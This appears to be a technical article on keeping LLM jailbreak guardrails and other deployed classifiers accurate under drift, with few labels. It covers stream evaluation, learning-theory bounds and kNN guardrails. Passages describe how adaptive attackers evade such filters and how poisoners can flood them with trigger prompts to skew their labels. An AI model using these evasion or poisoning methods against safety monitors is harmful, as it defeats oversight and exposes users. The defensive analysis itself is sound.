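# Adapting deployed classifiers to new attacks and changing data from a few labelled examples

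## What does it mean for a deployed classifier to adapt from a few examples?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a set of classes. For example, it might label a photograph as "cat" or "dog", or an email as spam or ordinary mail. Developers train it on labelled examples, which are inputs whose correct class somebody has recorded, and then deploy it. After that, users start sending different things, and if the classifier is used for security, attackers change their inputs to get past it. Researchers call any difference between a model's training data and the data it now receives distribution shift, or drift when it builds up over time.

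Developers can respond by gathering a large new dataset and retraining the classifier, which is slow and expensive. They can instead adapt it while it runs, with a few labelled examples or none, and with little computing power.

### A filter with a million inputs a day

A guardrail is a separate classifier that screens what goes into or comes out of a language model. It might screen a million prompts a day, almost all of them benign. Its false positive rate is the share of benign inputs that it wrongly flags, and its false negative rate is the share of attacks that it misses. At this volume, even a false positive rate of 0.1% means about 1,000 false alarms a day. The staff who read prompts and record whether each one is an attack can get through perhaps 50 a day, and this number is called the label budget.

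Now suppose that 100 of the million prompts are jailbreaks, written to get help that the model's developers trained it to refuse, and that the filter catches 90 of them. It then flags about 1,090 prompts, of which 8% are attacks. If staff draw their 50 at random from the flagged prompts, they find about four attacks a day, all of which the filter already catches. The ten it missed are among nearly 999,000 unflagged prompts. If staff instead draw their 50 at random from all traffic, they find an attack about once in 200 days, whether or not the filter caught it.

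A small number of labels has still improved detection considerably in practice. Miller et al. (2015), in *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection*, describe a system that treats human reviewers as a scarce source of labels. They tested it on 1.1 million files submitted over two and a half years to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products. Without reviewers, the system detected 72% of malware at a false positive rate of 0.5%. With 80 accurate reviews a day, it detected 89%. The result is old, though, and the reviewers could cover a relatively large share of the data. The sample averages some 1,200 files a day, so 80 reviews could cover about one file in fifteen, whereas fifty labels among a million prompts cover one in 20,000.

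### The stream protocol

Researchers compare adaptive methods on a stream, which is an ordered sequence of inputs. The rules prevent a method from using a label before that label would have been available. One round goes as follows.

1. An input arrives, or a small batch of them.
2. The model predicts a class, and that prediction stands.
3. Labels for some earlier inputs may arrive. Others come later or never.
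4. The model may update, using whatever labels and unlabelled inputs it has, within a fixed computing budget.
5. The next input arrives. Only predictions on these later inputs show whether the update helped.

This is usually called test-then-train or prequential evaluation. *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (Gomes, Grzenda and colleagues, 2021) defines verification latency as the delay between an input becoming available and its label becoming available, which is infinite if nobody ever labels the input. Labels can be immediate or delayed, and can cover all inputs or only some, which makes four settings. Most of the surveyed work on unlabelled streams assumed immediate labels for some of the inputs. The filter belongs to the setting with delayed labels for a few inputs, which the survey found barely explored.

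Delayed labels also complicate scoring. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) states that when a label comes, the evaluator must compare it with the prediction the model made when the input arrived, even if the model has improved since. Otherwise a method could get credit for blocking an attack that had already gone through.

Botos, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning*, measured how much accuracy a model loses when its labels arrive late. On a stream of photographs, a model learning to guess where each was taken reached 20.2% accuracy with no delay and 11.7% with labels 100 steps late (12,800 images, at 128 a step). About half of that loss appeared at a delay of ten steps, and going from 50 steps to 100 lowered accuracy by a further 1.1 points. The steepness of the curve depends on how fast the data changes, and three other datasets gave different curves,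 so these numbers shouldn't be applied to a prompt filter. Still, the early drop suggests that even slightly late labels may be much less useful than immediate ones.

A benchmark designer can score a model against true labels that the model never sees, but an operator doesn't have a full set of true labels. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (Prati and de Faria, 2026) points out that a model's own decisions can limit which labels become available. For example, a lender finds out who repays only among the applicants it accepted. A filter has the opposite gap if staff review only what it flags, because they get no labels for the prompts it lets through. Reviewing at random avoids this bias, but a window may then contain no attacks, a problem the paper also describes, and the share of attacks caught is then undefined (zero divided by zero). At 50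 random labels a day and one attack per 10,000 prompts, about 86% of months would contain no labelled attack. To handle late labels, the paper counts each pending input by the model's estimated class probabilities until its label arrives. This method recovered the share of attacks caught in some of the paper's real datasets but only partly corrected the other measures, and its error grows with the error in those probabilities.

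### Kinds of shift

Let x be an input and y its correct label. The joint probability P(x, y) is how often each pairing occurs. It can be written as P(x)P(y | x), which is how common an input is times how likely each label is for that input, or as P(y)P(x | y), which is how common a class is times how likely each input is within that class. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, found that researchers were using the same names for different things and proposed defining each shift by the factor that changes.

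In covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y | x) stays the same. *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (2020) gives the example of shoppers whose buying changes with the seasons while fraudsters behave as before. Old labels remain correct, but the classifier receives more inputs of a kind that was rare in its training data.

Label shift, also called prior probability shift, is a change in the class frequencies P(y) while P(x | y) stays the same. Suppose jailbreaks rise from 100 a day to 1,000, all of the familiar kinds. The filter still catches 90% of them and still flags 0.1% of benign prompts, but the share of its flags that are attacks rises from 8% to 47%. Anyone judging the filter by that share would conclude that it had improved enormously, and then that it had broken when the number of attacks fell again. Prati and de Faria therefore monitor recall (the share of attacks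 caught) and specificity (the share of benign inputs let through), which don't change under this kind of shift.

Concept shift is a change in the correct labels for the same inputs, so P(y | x) changes while P(x) stays the same. For example, an operator might rewrite its policy so that prompts it allowed on Friday count as harmful on Monday. The traffic is the same as before, so no number of unlabelled prompts can reveal the change, and somebody has to supply labels.

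An attacker who responds to the defence can cause any of these shifts, and usually causes several at once. If a filter learns to catch jailbreaks with a certain wording, attackers may switch to the style of ordinary homework questions. P(x) then changes because the mix of inputs is different, and P(y | x) changes because a style that was almost always innocent now sometimes hides an attack. Moreno-Torres and colleagues noted that adversaries tend to produce this unrestricted sort of shift, but elsewhere in the same paper they set aside simultaneous changes in both factors as rare and, at that time, impossible to solve. Such changes are normal for a security classifier. Unlike seasonal changes, they also depend on the classifier's last update. *Learn to Adapt* (2022), on drift in security data, uses the term adversarial drift and includes samples that an attacker injects to fool the drift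 detector.

### Few-shot learning, test-time adaptation and continual learning

Few-shot learning aims to produce a model that can recognise a new class from K labelled examples, with K usually between 1 and a few dozen. *Toward Few-Shot Learning in the Open World* (Xue, An and colleagues, 2025) defines an N-way K-shot task as a support set, with K labelled examples for each of N new classes, and a separate query set for the model to classify. Developers first split a large labelled dataset of other classes into many small practice tasks, each with its own support and query set, and tune the model until it does well on such tasks in general. The method therefore needs many labelled examples of other classes before it can learn new ones from a few. It needs little memory beyond the support set, and it hardly accounts for change over time, since each task is independent. The standard setting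 leaves out wrong labels, inputs from classes that nobody has named yet, the accumulation of classes over time, and new data that differs in kind from the practice data. Wrong labels would hurt the filter badly, because with five examples of a new jailbreak, one mistake affects a fifth of the evidence. A support set with equal numbers of each class also doesn't reflect the fact that benign prompts outnumber attacks by 10,000 to one.

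Test-time adaptation uses no new labels. Xiao and Snoek (2024), in *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time*, describe it as training only on the original data, then using incoming unlabelled inputs to adjust either the model or the input during use. *GoTTA be Diverse* (2026) writes the loop as θₜ ← Adapt(θₜ₋₁, Xₜ; L), where θ is the model's parameters, Xₜ is the current batch and L is a loss that needs no labels. Such a loss can use pseudo-labels, which are the model's own predictions treated as true labels. The original training data is normally unavailable during adaptation. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) covers a harder variant, in which the data shifts from one distribution to the next and the parameters are never reset. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) warns that adapting without resets and without the original data raises the risk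 that the model drifts.

Test-time adaptation has no outside check on whether an update helped. *GoTTA be Diverse* lists redundant batches, class imbalance and accumulating errors as weak points, and prompt traffic is extremely imbalanced. According to Xiao and Snoek, the large majority of methods address only covariate shift. Botos and colleagues tried 12 methods that use the newest unlabelled data, including test-time adaptation, and none beat plain training on the labels that arrived late when given the same computing budget.

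In continual learning, the model still gets labels, but it learns a sequence of tasks or attacks and has to stay good at the earlier ones. The characteristic failure is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new data erodes old abilities. *Continual Learning on a Diet* (2024) studies a setting close to the filter's. At each step a batch of images arrives, only some of them labelled, and the algorithm has a fixed number of training iterations to learn from them, with the aim of doing well on every distribution so far. The paper assumes enough storage for all labelled data, which is easy for the filter because 50 labels a day come to 18,250 prompts a year. But the filter's labels are much sparser than in one of the paper's experiments, where 1% of the images had labels, 200 times the filter's share. The setting also takes the order of tasks as given, whereas an attacker who notices that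 the filter has forgotten an old jailbreak will bring it back. This is one reason research on continual adversarial defence studies sequences of attacks.

### Attackers who ignore, evade or poison

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy, distinguishes two ways of subverting a classifier's decisions. In evasion, the attacker alters an input, producing an adversarial example that the model misclassifies. In poisoning, the attacker tampers with what the model learns from, for instance by inserting training data. The taxonomy places evasion in the deployment stage and poisoning in the training stage. These stages overlap when a classifier updates while it runs. A prompt sent to it may later become a training example, so anyone who can send a prompt can attempt both attacks.

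The easiest attacker to defend against ignores the defence and sends jailbreaks that are already circulating. An adaptive attacker knows the defence, including how it updates, and searches for inputs that get past it. A poisoning attacker sends inputs to influence what the classifier learns.

Many evaluations use a fixed set of old attacks. Let S(a, D) be the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim, when attack a is used against defence D. A test with a fixed collection a₀ measures S(a₀, D). An adaptive attacker obtains the maximum of S(a, D) over all attacks within reach, which is at least S(a₀, D) and could be anything up to 100%. A measured 2% against old jailbreaks is therefore only a lower bound on the adaptive attacker's success rate. A poisoner also changes D. If z is the series of inputs sent in advance, the defence becomes D(z), and the attacker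 chooses z and a together. Even a proof that today's filter resists evasion would cover only its current parameters, which the next update replaces. Some poisoners want only to make the filter block ordinary users, which raises the false positive rate while the attack success rate stays at zero.

Vassilev and colleagues classify adaptive attacks as white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system. They concede that this is a very strong assumption but justify it as a test of the worst case. They also observe that many defences are used because they appear to work, have no security proof, and may fail the next time attackers change technique.

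The risk of poisoning depends a good deal on who assigns the labels. If staff do, the attacker controls the inputs but not the labels, which the taxonomy calls clean-label poisoning. If the filter trains on pseudo-labels, no independent person checks them. An attacker can still do harm when honest staff assign the labels. Suppose somebody sends 1,090 harmless prompts a day that reliably trigger the filter. These make up about 0.1% of the traffic but double the number of flagged prompts, so staff who label a random 50 of the flagged prompts find two attacks instead of four.

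### Demands that pull against each other

A filter's operator wants it to adapt quickly from few labels, without losing accuracy on what it already handled or letting attackers steer it. Fast updates make steering easier. An update within minutes of a new jailbreak closes the gap before many people exploit it, but it also uses inputs that nobody has had time to check. Holding updates back for a day gives staff time to review those inputs, but attackers can exploit the gap in the meantime.

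Using only a few labels has similar drawbacks. An attacker who gets m bad examples into a set of K controls m/K of the evidence, so a single bad example makes up 20% of a set of five but 0.2% of a set of 500. Few labels also make it hard to tell whether an update did harm. If an update doubled the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.2%, the expected number of false alarms among 50 benign prompts would rise from 0.05 to 0.1, too small a difference to detect. The operator would still notice the change after release, because daily flags would rise by about a thousand, but a rise in missed attacks would not produce such a signal. The operator can check for missed attacks by running each new version on a stored collection of old attacks and old benign prompts before releasing it, but that takes computing time, and the new jailbreak keeps working until the check is done.

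## How many labelled examples are enough?

The number of labels a classifier needs depends on how flexible it is, how fast its data changes, and whether anyone alters inputs to fool it. Learning theory gives a fairly precise answer when data changes slowly, and by that standard 50 labels a day is very few for a filter with a million inputs. A classifier under attack needs even more labels. Checking an update before relying on it also adds to the number, and usually takes more data than making the update.

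### Too little data or stale data

Suppose a classifier trains on the r most recent labelled inputs. If r is small, the classifier learns chance patterns in those few inputs, while if r is large, many of the inputs reflect conditions that have since changed.

Let d be the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the type of classifier in use, which measures its flexibility. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that classifiers of that type can label in every possible way with two labels. A linear rule on nine numerical features has d = 10. A large neural network has a far higher d, though developers can lower it by training only a small final layer on features from a pretrained model. Let D be the most that the joint distribution of inputs and labels can change from one input to the next, measured as the largest change in the probability of any event.

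With r examples, the error from having too little data is about √(d/r). An input from t steps ago came from a distribution at most tD away from the current one, so the error from stale data is at most about rD. Together, and ignoring constants:

error ≈ √(d/r) + rD

The first term falls as r grows and the second rises. Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives the best window, r = (d/(4D²))^(1/3). At that window the first term is twice the second, so the total is 3rD, or about 1.9(dD)^(1/3).

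With d = 10 and D = 10⁻⁷, the best window is about 63,000 inputs, and the error is about 0.019 higher than that of the best classifier of the same type on current data. Older labelled data is too stale to reduce this excess error. Halving it would take data that drifts an eighth as fast, or a classifier with an eighth of the VC dimension.

The cube root depends on the assumptions, and clean labels make the error much smaller when data drifts. Helmbold and Long (1994), in *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements*, assumed that labels contain no mistakes and that the correct labelling rule drifts while the input distribution stays fixed. The error from too little data is then about d/r instead of √(d/r), and the total is about √(dD), apart from a logarithmic factor. In the example, that is 0.001, compared with 0.01 for (dD)^(1/3).

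In *Learning with a Slowly Changing Distribution*, Bartlett (1992) let the distribution of the inputs change too. His upper bound on the error falls at first as examples accumulate, then levels off at a value set by the rate of change. In *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions*, Barve and Long (1996) studied the general case, where inputs and labels drift together and even the best classifier makes some mistakes. They showed that no algorithm can guarantee an error within ε of the best classifier's if the drift per input exceeds about ε³/d, but that an algorithm can if the drift is slightly slower. Setting the drift per input, D, equal to ε³/d gives an excess error ε of (dD)^(1/3).

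These results measure drift by the total change in the distribution, which can be large even when it makes no difference to the classifier. *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions* (Mohri and Muñoz Medina, 2012) instead uses the discrepancy, which is the largest change in expected loss for any classifier of the type in use. The discrepancy is never larger than the total change. The paper also gives the constants, and its formula for the window matches the one above if two of them add up to 1. One of the two is already about 0.86 for d = 10 and 95% confidence, so the sum is probably higher. If the sum were 4, the window and the error would both be about 2.5 times as large.

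An operator who wants to use any of these formulas has to know D, and usually doesn't. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, found a way to choose the window without it:

1. Start with a window that holds only the latest input.
2. Compare the latest r inputs with the latest 2r, and look for any classifier whose error rate differs between the two sets by more than sampling noise would explain.
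3. If there is none, double the window and repeat.
4. If there is one, stop and train on the latest r.

For two-class problems, the algorithm makes the comparison in step 2 by training a classifier. It flips the labels of the newer half of the data and looks for the classifier with the lowest error on both halves together. If nothing has changed, the flipped labels contradict the unflipped ones, and no classifier gets much below 50% error. If the labelling rule has changed, some classifier can fit both halves.

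Mazzetto and Upfal proved that this procedure does as well, up to a constant factor, as one that knows the best window in advance. They also proved that for any algorithm there is some drifting sequence on which, with probability at least 1/8, it does about as badly as the trade-off predicts. Real data can be easier than this worst case. For example, if a labelling rule alternates between two similar versions, it changes at every step but old data never becomes very outdated, so the procedure can use a much longer window. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) improves on this for the problem of estimating how often each category occurs, by estimating the sampling error from the data instead of assuming the worst case.

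### When only some inputs have labels

Suppose that staff label only a random fraction q of the inputs. A window of r inputs then contains qr labels, so the first term becomes √(d/(qr)), which is the same as replacing d with d/q. The inputs still go stale at the same rate, so the best window and the error both grow by a factor of (1/q)^(1/3).

With 1% of inputs labelled, and d and D as above, the best window is about 292,000 inputs. It contains about 2,900 labels, and the error is about 0.088. Cutting the labels a hundredfold raises the error less than fivefold, because the window can include older inputs to make up for some of the lost labels.

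The guardrail's staff can label only one prompt in 20,000. With the same d and D, the best window would be 1.7 million prompts, containing about 85 labels. The formula gives an error of 0.51, which is no better than tossing a coin. For an error of 0.1, the traffic could change by no more than about 0.07 percentage points a day, and the filter would train on the last 45 days of labels, about 2,250 of them. Labels that arrive k inputs late add about kD to the error, because everything in the window is k steps older. At D = 10⁻⁷ and a million prompts a day, a one-day delay adds 0.1.

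This calculation assumes that staff pick prompts to label at random. Well-chosen prompts can be more informative. *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (Hanneke, Kanade and Yang, 2015) gives bounds on how many requested labels are sufficient when the labelling rule changes over time.

Even an error of 0.1 would be useless for the guardrail. Only 100 of its million prompts are attacks, so a filter that lets everything through has an error of 0.0001. The theory counts all mistakes equally, so an operator who cares about rare attacks needs a bound for the attacks alone. That bound depends on the number of labelled attacks, and random labelling yields one every 200 days.

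### Sudden changes

All of this assumes that the distribution moves by at most D at each step. Seasonal changes in shopping might satisfy that, but an attacker who has found a new kind of jailbreak can switch to it between one prompt and the next. Labelled examples of the old jailbreaks may then not help the classifier detect the new one.

Helmbold and Long used an extreme case to show why they needed the assumption. If an adversary randomly picks either "everything is positive" or "everything is negative" as the next labelling rule, no learner can expect to be right more than half the time, however many past examples it has. They also assumed that the adversary chooses the whole sequence of rules before any examples appear, whereas a real attacker can watch how the filter responds before choosing.

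*Learning changing concepts by exploiting the structure of change*, by Bartlett, Ben-David and Kulkarni, studies other restrictions, including one that allows arbitrary changes as long as they are infrequent, which is closer to how attacks arrive. In the worst case, a learner can use only the n labels it has received since the last change. With d = 10, reaching an error of 0.1 then takes about 1,000 labels by the √(d/n) formula, or 20 days of the guardrail's budget. If the labels contain no mistakes and some classifier of the chosen type is perfect, the d/n formula applies and 100 labels, or two days of the budget, are enough. A fixed window is a disadvantage in the meantime, because after 1,000 inputs of the new kind, a window of 63,000 is still 98% old data.

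Mazzetto and Upfal's procedure can cut the window off at a sudden change only if the change is large enough to exceed its detection threshold. Suppose all 100 daily attackers switch to a new jailbreak at once. This affects 0.01% of the traffic, so no classifier's overall error rate can change by more than 0.0001. For a window of r labelled prompts, the threshold is about 4√(d/r) at best. With d = 10, it falls below 0.0001 only when the window exceeds 16 billion labelled prompts, or about 44 years of traffic. An operator could run the procedure on attacks alone, where the same switch would be a complete change of distribution, but that requires labelled examples of the new attack, which may not exist on its first day.

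### Robustness takes more examples

A security classifier also has to resist inputs altered to fool it, and learning to do this can take many more examples than learning to classify unaltered inputs. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, demonstrated this gap in a model simple enough to work out by hand.

Each input in the model is a list of p numbers. One class is centred on a point θ and the other on −θ, where a typical coordinate of θ is about 1 in size. An example is the centre of its class plus random noise on every coordinate, with standard deviation σ of about c·p^(1/4), where c is a small constant. When p is large, the noise on any one coordinate is much larger than the signal, but all p coordinates together identify the class reliably.

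One labelled example is enough for ordinary accuracy. To classify a new input, the learner multiplies it by the labelled example coordinate by coordinate, adds up the products, and predicts the example's class if the sum is positive. The signal contributes about p to the sum. The noise partly cancels and contributes about σ²√p, which equals c²p. If c is small, the signal outweighs the noise, and Schmidt and colleagues prove that the error is at most 1% with high probability.

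An attacker who can change every coordinate by up to ε pushes each one in whichever direction hurts the classifier, which shifts the sum by ε times the total size of the learner's weights. If the learner has averaged n examples, the noise left in each weight is about σ/√n, so the attacker can shift the sum by about εpσ/√n. The classifier withstands the attack only if this shift is smaller than the signal p, so n must exceed about ε²σ². Since σ² is proportional to √p, the number of examples needed grows as ε²√p.

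No learning algorithm can do much better. Schmidt and colleagues proved that with fewer than about ε²√p/log p examples, every algorithm has a robust error close to 50%. In the proof, the attacker estimates the class centres from the training examples and uses that estimate to shift inputs from each class towards the other. The classes then overlap, and nothing in the training examples can separate them. The same shift works against every classifier trained on that data, so the attacker doesn't need to know which one is in use.

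A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 coordinates, and the square root of that is about 55. At 224 by 224 pixels the square root is about 388, so the model predicts that a robust classifier needs about seven times as many examples for the larger images, and that one example is still enough for ordinary accuracy.

But the gap depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues also analysed a model in which every coordinate is either +1 or −1. Rounding each coordinate to the nearest allowed value undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is again enough, even against an attacker. Consistent with this, they found that adding a thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of examples needed for robust accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that are nearly black and white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. A network trained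 to resist attacks on CIFAR-10 reached about 47% accuracy on attacked test images, around 50 points lower than on attacked training images. On SVHN, a set of over 600,000 photographs of house numbers, ordinary accuracy levelled off with far fewer examples than robust accuracy did.

It's unclear how far this applies to prompts. Words are discrete, like the coordinates in the second model, but an attacker who rewrites a prompt replaces words with other legitimate words, which no rounding step can undo. Even so, it seems that five examples of a new attack may teach a classifier to recognise that exact attack but not slightly altered versions of it.

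### Unlabelled inputs as a substitute

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) replied in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* that the extra examples don't need labels. Robustness mainly requires a classifier's output to stay the same when an input changes slightly, and checking this doesn't require the correct class.

They used the same Gaussian model, adjusted so that ordinary accuracy takes n₀ labels instead of one. In their method, self-training, a first classifier learns from the n₀ labels and assigns pseudo-labels to many unlabelled inputs. A second classifier then learns from the pseudo-labelled inputs. In the proof, the pseudo-labels need to be right only about 58% of the time, because averaging over many inputs cancels the noise and leaves the signal from the small excess of correct labels.

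With labels alone, 4ε²√(p/n₀) times n₀ examples are enough for a robust error of 0.1%. Self-training reaches the same error with n₀ labels plus 288ε²√(p/n₀) times n₀ unlabelled inputs. The theorem applies only when ε²√(p/n₀) is above some constant that the paper doesn't specify. If ε²√(p/n₀) is 10 and n₀ is 50, the classifier needs either 2,000 labels, or 50 labels and 144,000 unlabelled inputs. The guardrail receives 144,000 prompts in under four hours, so self-training looks very attractive.

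However, the unlabelled inputs have to be relevant. If only a fraction α of them carry any information about the classes, the number of relevant inputs required grows by a factor of 1/α, so the total grows by a factor of 1/α². If 10% are relevant, the total rises from 144,000 to 14.4 million.

Carmon and colleagues then tested the method on real images. With 500,000 unlabelled images added to CIFAR-10's 50,000 labelled ones, accuracy under the strongest attack they tried was 62.5%, against 55.4% for the best comparable method without the extra images. Self-training without a loss designed for robustness scored 96.4% on unaltered images but 0% under attack. Unlabelled data therefore improves robustness only if the training procedure is designed for it. On SVHN, adding 531,000 images with their labels removed to 73,000 labelled ones raised robust accuracy by 4 to 10 points. Restoring the true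 labels added at most one further point.

These experiments support the claim that inputs matter more than labels for robustness, but they are far from few-shot learning. The first classifier learned from tens of thousands of labels, which made its pseudo-labels good. Also, none of the unlabelled images came from an attacker.

Attias, Hanneke and Mansour (2022), in *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability*, studied whether the saving extends beyond the Gaussian model, to any type of classifier and any set of permitted alterations. If some classifier of the chosen type makes no mistakes even under attack, learning can take arbitrarily fewer labels than it would from labelled examples alone, provided the learner has as many unlabelled inputs as it would otherwise have needed labelled ones. For any n, they give a problem that takes at least n labels when learning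 from labelled examples alone, but only a constant number when about n unlabelled inputs are available.

The result is weaker when no classifier is perfect. Let η be the lowest robust error that any classifier of that type achieves. With few labels, the method guarantees an error of at most about 3η. If the best possible filter misclassified 5% of inputs under attack, the guarantee would be about 15%. In the worst case, unlabelled data doesn't help a learner get close to η itself, and the learner needs about as many labels as the known minimum for learning from labelled data alone. This matters for prompts, where staff often disagree about what counts as harmful and no filter is likely to be perfect.

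More recent work hasn't changed the main conclusion. *Robust Alignment* (2026) restates the gap of √p/log p and derives that about √p unlabelled inputs can close it in the Gaussian model. Researchers can also generate the additional images. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on enough synthetic images from generative models that each image appeared only once in training. A generator can't easily produce examples of an attack that nobody has seen yet.

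### Checking an update

An operator may be able to update a filter with ten labels, but showing that the update is safe to release takes far more. If the updated filter has a false positive rate f, the probability that it raises no false alarms on n independent benign inputs is (1 − f)ⁿ. This probability is 5% when f ≈ 3/n, so an operator who sees no false alarms in n inputs can be 95% confident that the rate is at most about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule, for n above 30, to surgeons who had not yet had a complication with a new procedure.

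The operator therefore needs about 3,000 benign prompts with no false alarms to show that the guardrail's false positive rate is at most 0.1%. At 50 labels a day, collecting them takes 60 days. The number rises to about 4,700 prompts if there is one false alarm and about 7,800 if there are three.

The test also rejects many good updates. An update with a true false-alarm rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 prompts without a false alarm. An update with a rate of 0.01% passes about 74% of the time. An operator who wants to accept most good updates needs a larger test set and a rule that tolerates a few false alarms.

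The operator can collect the benign prompts in advance, so the 60 days needn't delay each update. But stored prompts become outdated, and reusing them weakens the guarantee. Suppose the operator tests 20 candidate versions, each of which wrongly flags 0.1% of benign prompts, and releases one that raises no false alarms in the test. Each version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and if their errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. To keep that overall chance at 5%, the operator would need about 6,000 prompts.

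*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule of three for a different reason. The rule gives a pessimistic limit rather than a best estimate, and the pessimism compounds when someone combines several limits. The limit can also make comparisons between versions misleading. If one version raises no false alarms on 300 prompts and another raises none on 3,000, the first gets a limit ten times as high, although neither has made a mistake. The limit is suitable for deciding whether a version has been tested enough, but much less suitable for choosing between versions.

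The same calculation applies to catching attacks. A filter with detection rate s catches all of n independent attacks with probability sⁿ. If it catches all n in a test, solving sⁿ = 0.05 for s gives the lowest detection rate that the result supports.

| Test attacks, all caught | Detection rate supported with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | at least 55% |
| 10 | at least 74% |
| 20 | at least 86% |
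| 59 | at least 95% |
| 299 | at least 99% |

A filter that catches ten out of ten test attacks could thus still miss a quarter of all such attacks. The test attacks also have to be separate from the support set, since a filter will probably catch the ten examples it trained on even if it misses others. Collecting 59 attacks solely by labelling random samples of the guardrail's traffic would take about 32 years. In practice staff would write test attacks or gather them from public collections, but those may differ from what attackers send.

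The calculation also assumes that the ten attacks are independent draws from the attack the filter will face. If all ten are rewordings of one prompt, they may be worth little more than a single draw, and catching one draw supports a detection rate of only 5%. An adaptive attacker's prompts aren't random draws. Even an attacker who just tries four independent versions against a filter with a 74% detection rate gets at least one through about 70% of the time.

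## Which parts of the model change, and what does an update cost?

An operator with five labelled examples of a new attack can use them to change one number in a classifier, a few thousand numbers, or all of its billions of weights. Small changes take little compute and are easy to undo, but they correct only certain mistakes. Larger changes can correct more, but can also make the classifier worse on inputs unrelated to the attack. If the classifier is a language model, the operator can also leave the weights alone and change its instructions.

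### Moving the threshold

Most classifiers compute a score for each input and flag it if the score is above a threshold. Suppose the guardrail's threshold is 0.5, and five examples of a new jailbreak score 0.31, 0.36, 0.40, 0.44 and 0.47. The operator can catch all five by lowering the threshold to just under 0.31. The change requires storing only one number and adds no computation per prompt. If later jailbreaks of this kind are independent draws from the same distribution, the chance that the next one scores above the lowest of K examples is K/(K + 1), which is 83% for K = 5.

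However, moving the threshold doesn't change the order of the scores. If 2% of benign prompts also score above 0.31, the guardrail now flags 20,000 of them a day instead of 1,000. A common measure of the order is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random benign input. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier. Because it doesn't depend on the threshold, the operator can improve it only by changing how the classifier computes the scores.

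### Nearest neighbours

A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called features, and its last layer converts these into a score. Similar inputs usually get similar features. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores the features of labelled examples, measures the distance from each new input's features to all of them, and combines the labels of the closest few to classify the input. The operator can update it for a new attack by storing the features of K labelled examples, and can undo the update exactly by deleting them.

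kNNGuard is a guardrail that works in this way, without any training. Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, tested it with two open language models of about four billion parameters each. It stores 50 allowed and 50 forbidden examples, and handles a new prompt as follows.

1. The language model reads the prompt once, without generating text. The filter takes the model's internal state at the last token (a word or part of a word) from nine layers.
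2. At each layer, the 13 closest stored examples vote, and closer examples count for more.
3. The filter averages the nine votes, giving more weight to layers that separate the stored classes well.
4. A small separate model turns the prompt into one list of features, and the filter takes a second vote on those. It uses whichever vote is more decisive, or blends them if they are about equally decisive.

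The stored internal states contain about 2.3 million numbers, or 4.6 megabytes at two bytes each. The AUROC figures below are averages over the two models on a public content-moderation dataset. Short prompts have up to 256 tokens, and long prompts have more than 1,000.

| Test prompts and stored examples | Internal states only | Both votes combined |
|---|---|---|
| Short prompts, short examples | 0.742 | 0.778 |
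| Long prompts, short examples | 0.554 | 0.721 |
| Long prompts, separate store of long examples | 0.722 | 0.886 |
| The same, scoring the prompt every 256 tokens | 0.828 | 0.853 |

The internal state at the last token changes with prompt length, so a long prompt's state is far from that of every short example, whether or not the prompt is harmful. Adding a separate store of long examples fixes much of this but doubles the number of labels from 100 to 200. Ronchetti also tried a single store of 100 labelled examples, half short and half long. This reached an AUROC of 0.876 on long prompts but lowered the AUROC on short ones by about 0.03. Scoring every 256 tokens improved detection from the internal states because a harmful passage no longer had to show up in the last token's state. The combined score fell in that test because it also used a different small model, which did worse on this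 dataset.

How well the repairs work depends on the task. When the filter classified whether an answer agreed with a source passage, its AUROC using internal states fell from 0.994 on short inputs to 0.556 on long ones, and the separate store raised the long-input figure only to 0.607.

Even an AUROC of 0.886 is probably much too low for a guardrail that screens a million prompts a day. If the scores of attacks and benign prompts followed bell curves of equal width, the guardrail would catch only about 8% of attacks at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

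### Class prototypes

Instead of storing every example, a classifier can store one average per class. *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (2017) introduced this method. If f(x) is the feature list of input x, the prototype of class k is the mean over its K support examples:

cₖ = (1/K) Σ f(xᵢ)

The classifier then measures the distance d from a new input to each prototype and converts the distances into probabilities, using the formula that *Episodic fine-tuning prototypical networks for optimization-based few-shot learning* (2024) gives:

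P(y = k | x) = exp(−d(f(x), cₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(−d(f(x), cⱼ))

Developers train the network f on few-shot practice tasks before deployment. After that, f stays fixed and only the class averages change. *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020) points out that classifying an input by these averages takes fewer comparisons than checking it against every stored example.

Suppose a classifier uses two features and its benign prototype is at (1, 2). Five correctly labelled attacks at (6, 2), (8, 2), (7, 1), (7, 3) and (7, 2) give an attack prototype at (7, 2). A new benign prompt at (3.8, 2) is 2.8 from the benign prototype and 3.2 from the attack prototype, so the classifier gives it a 40% probability of being an attack and lets it through.

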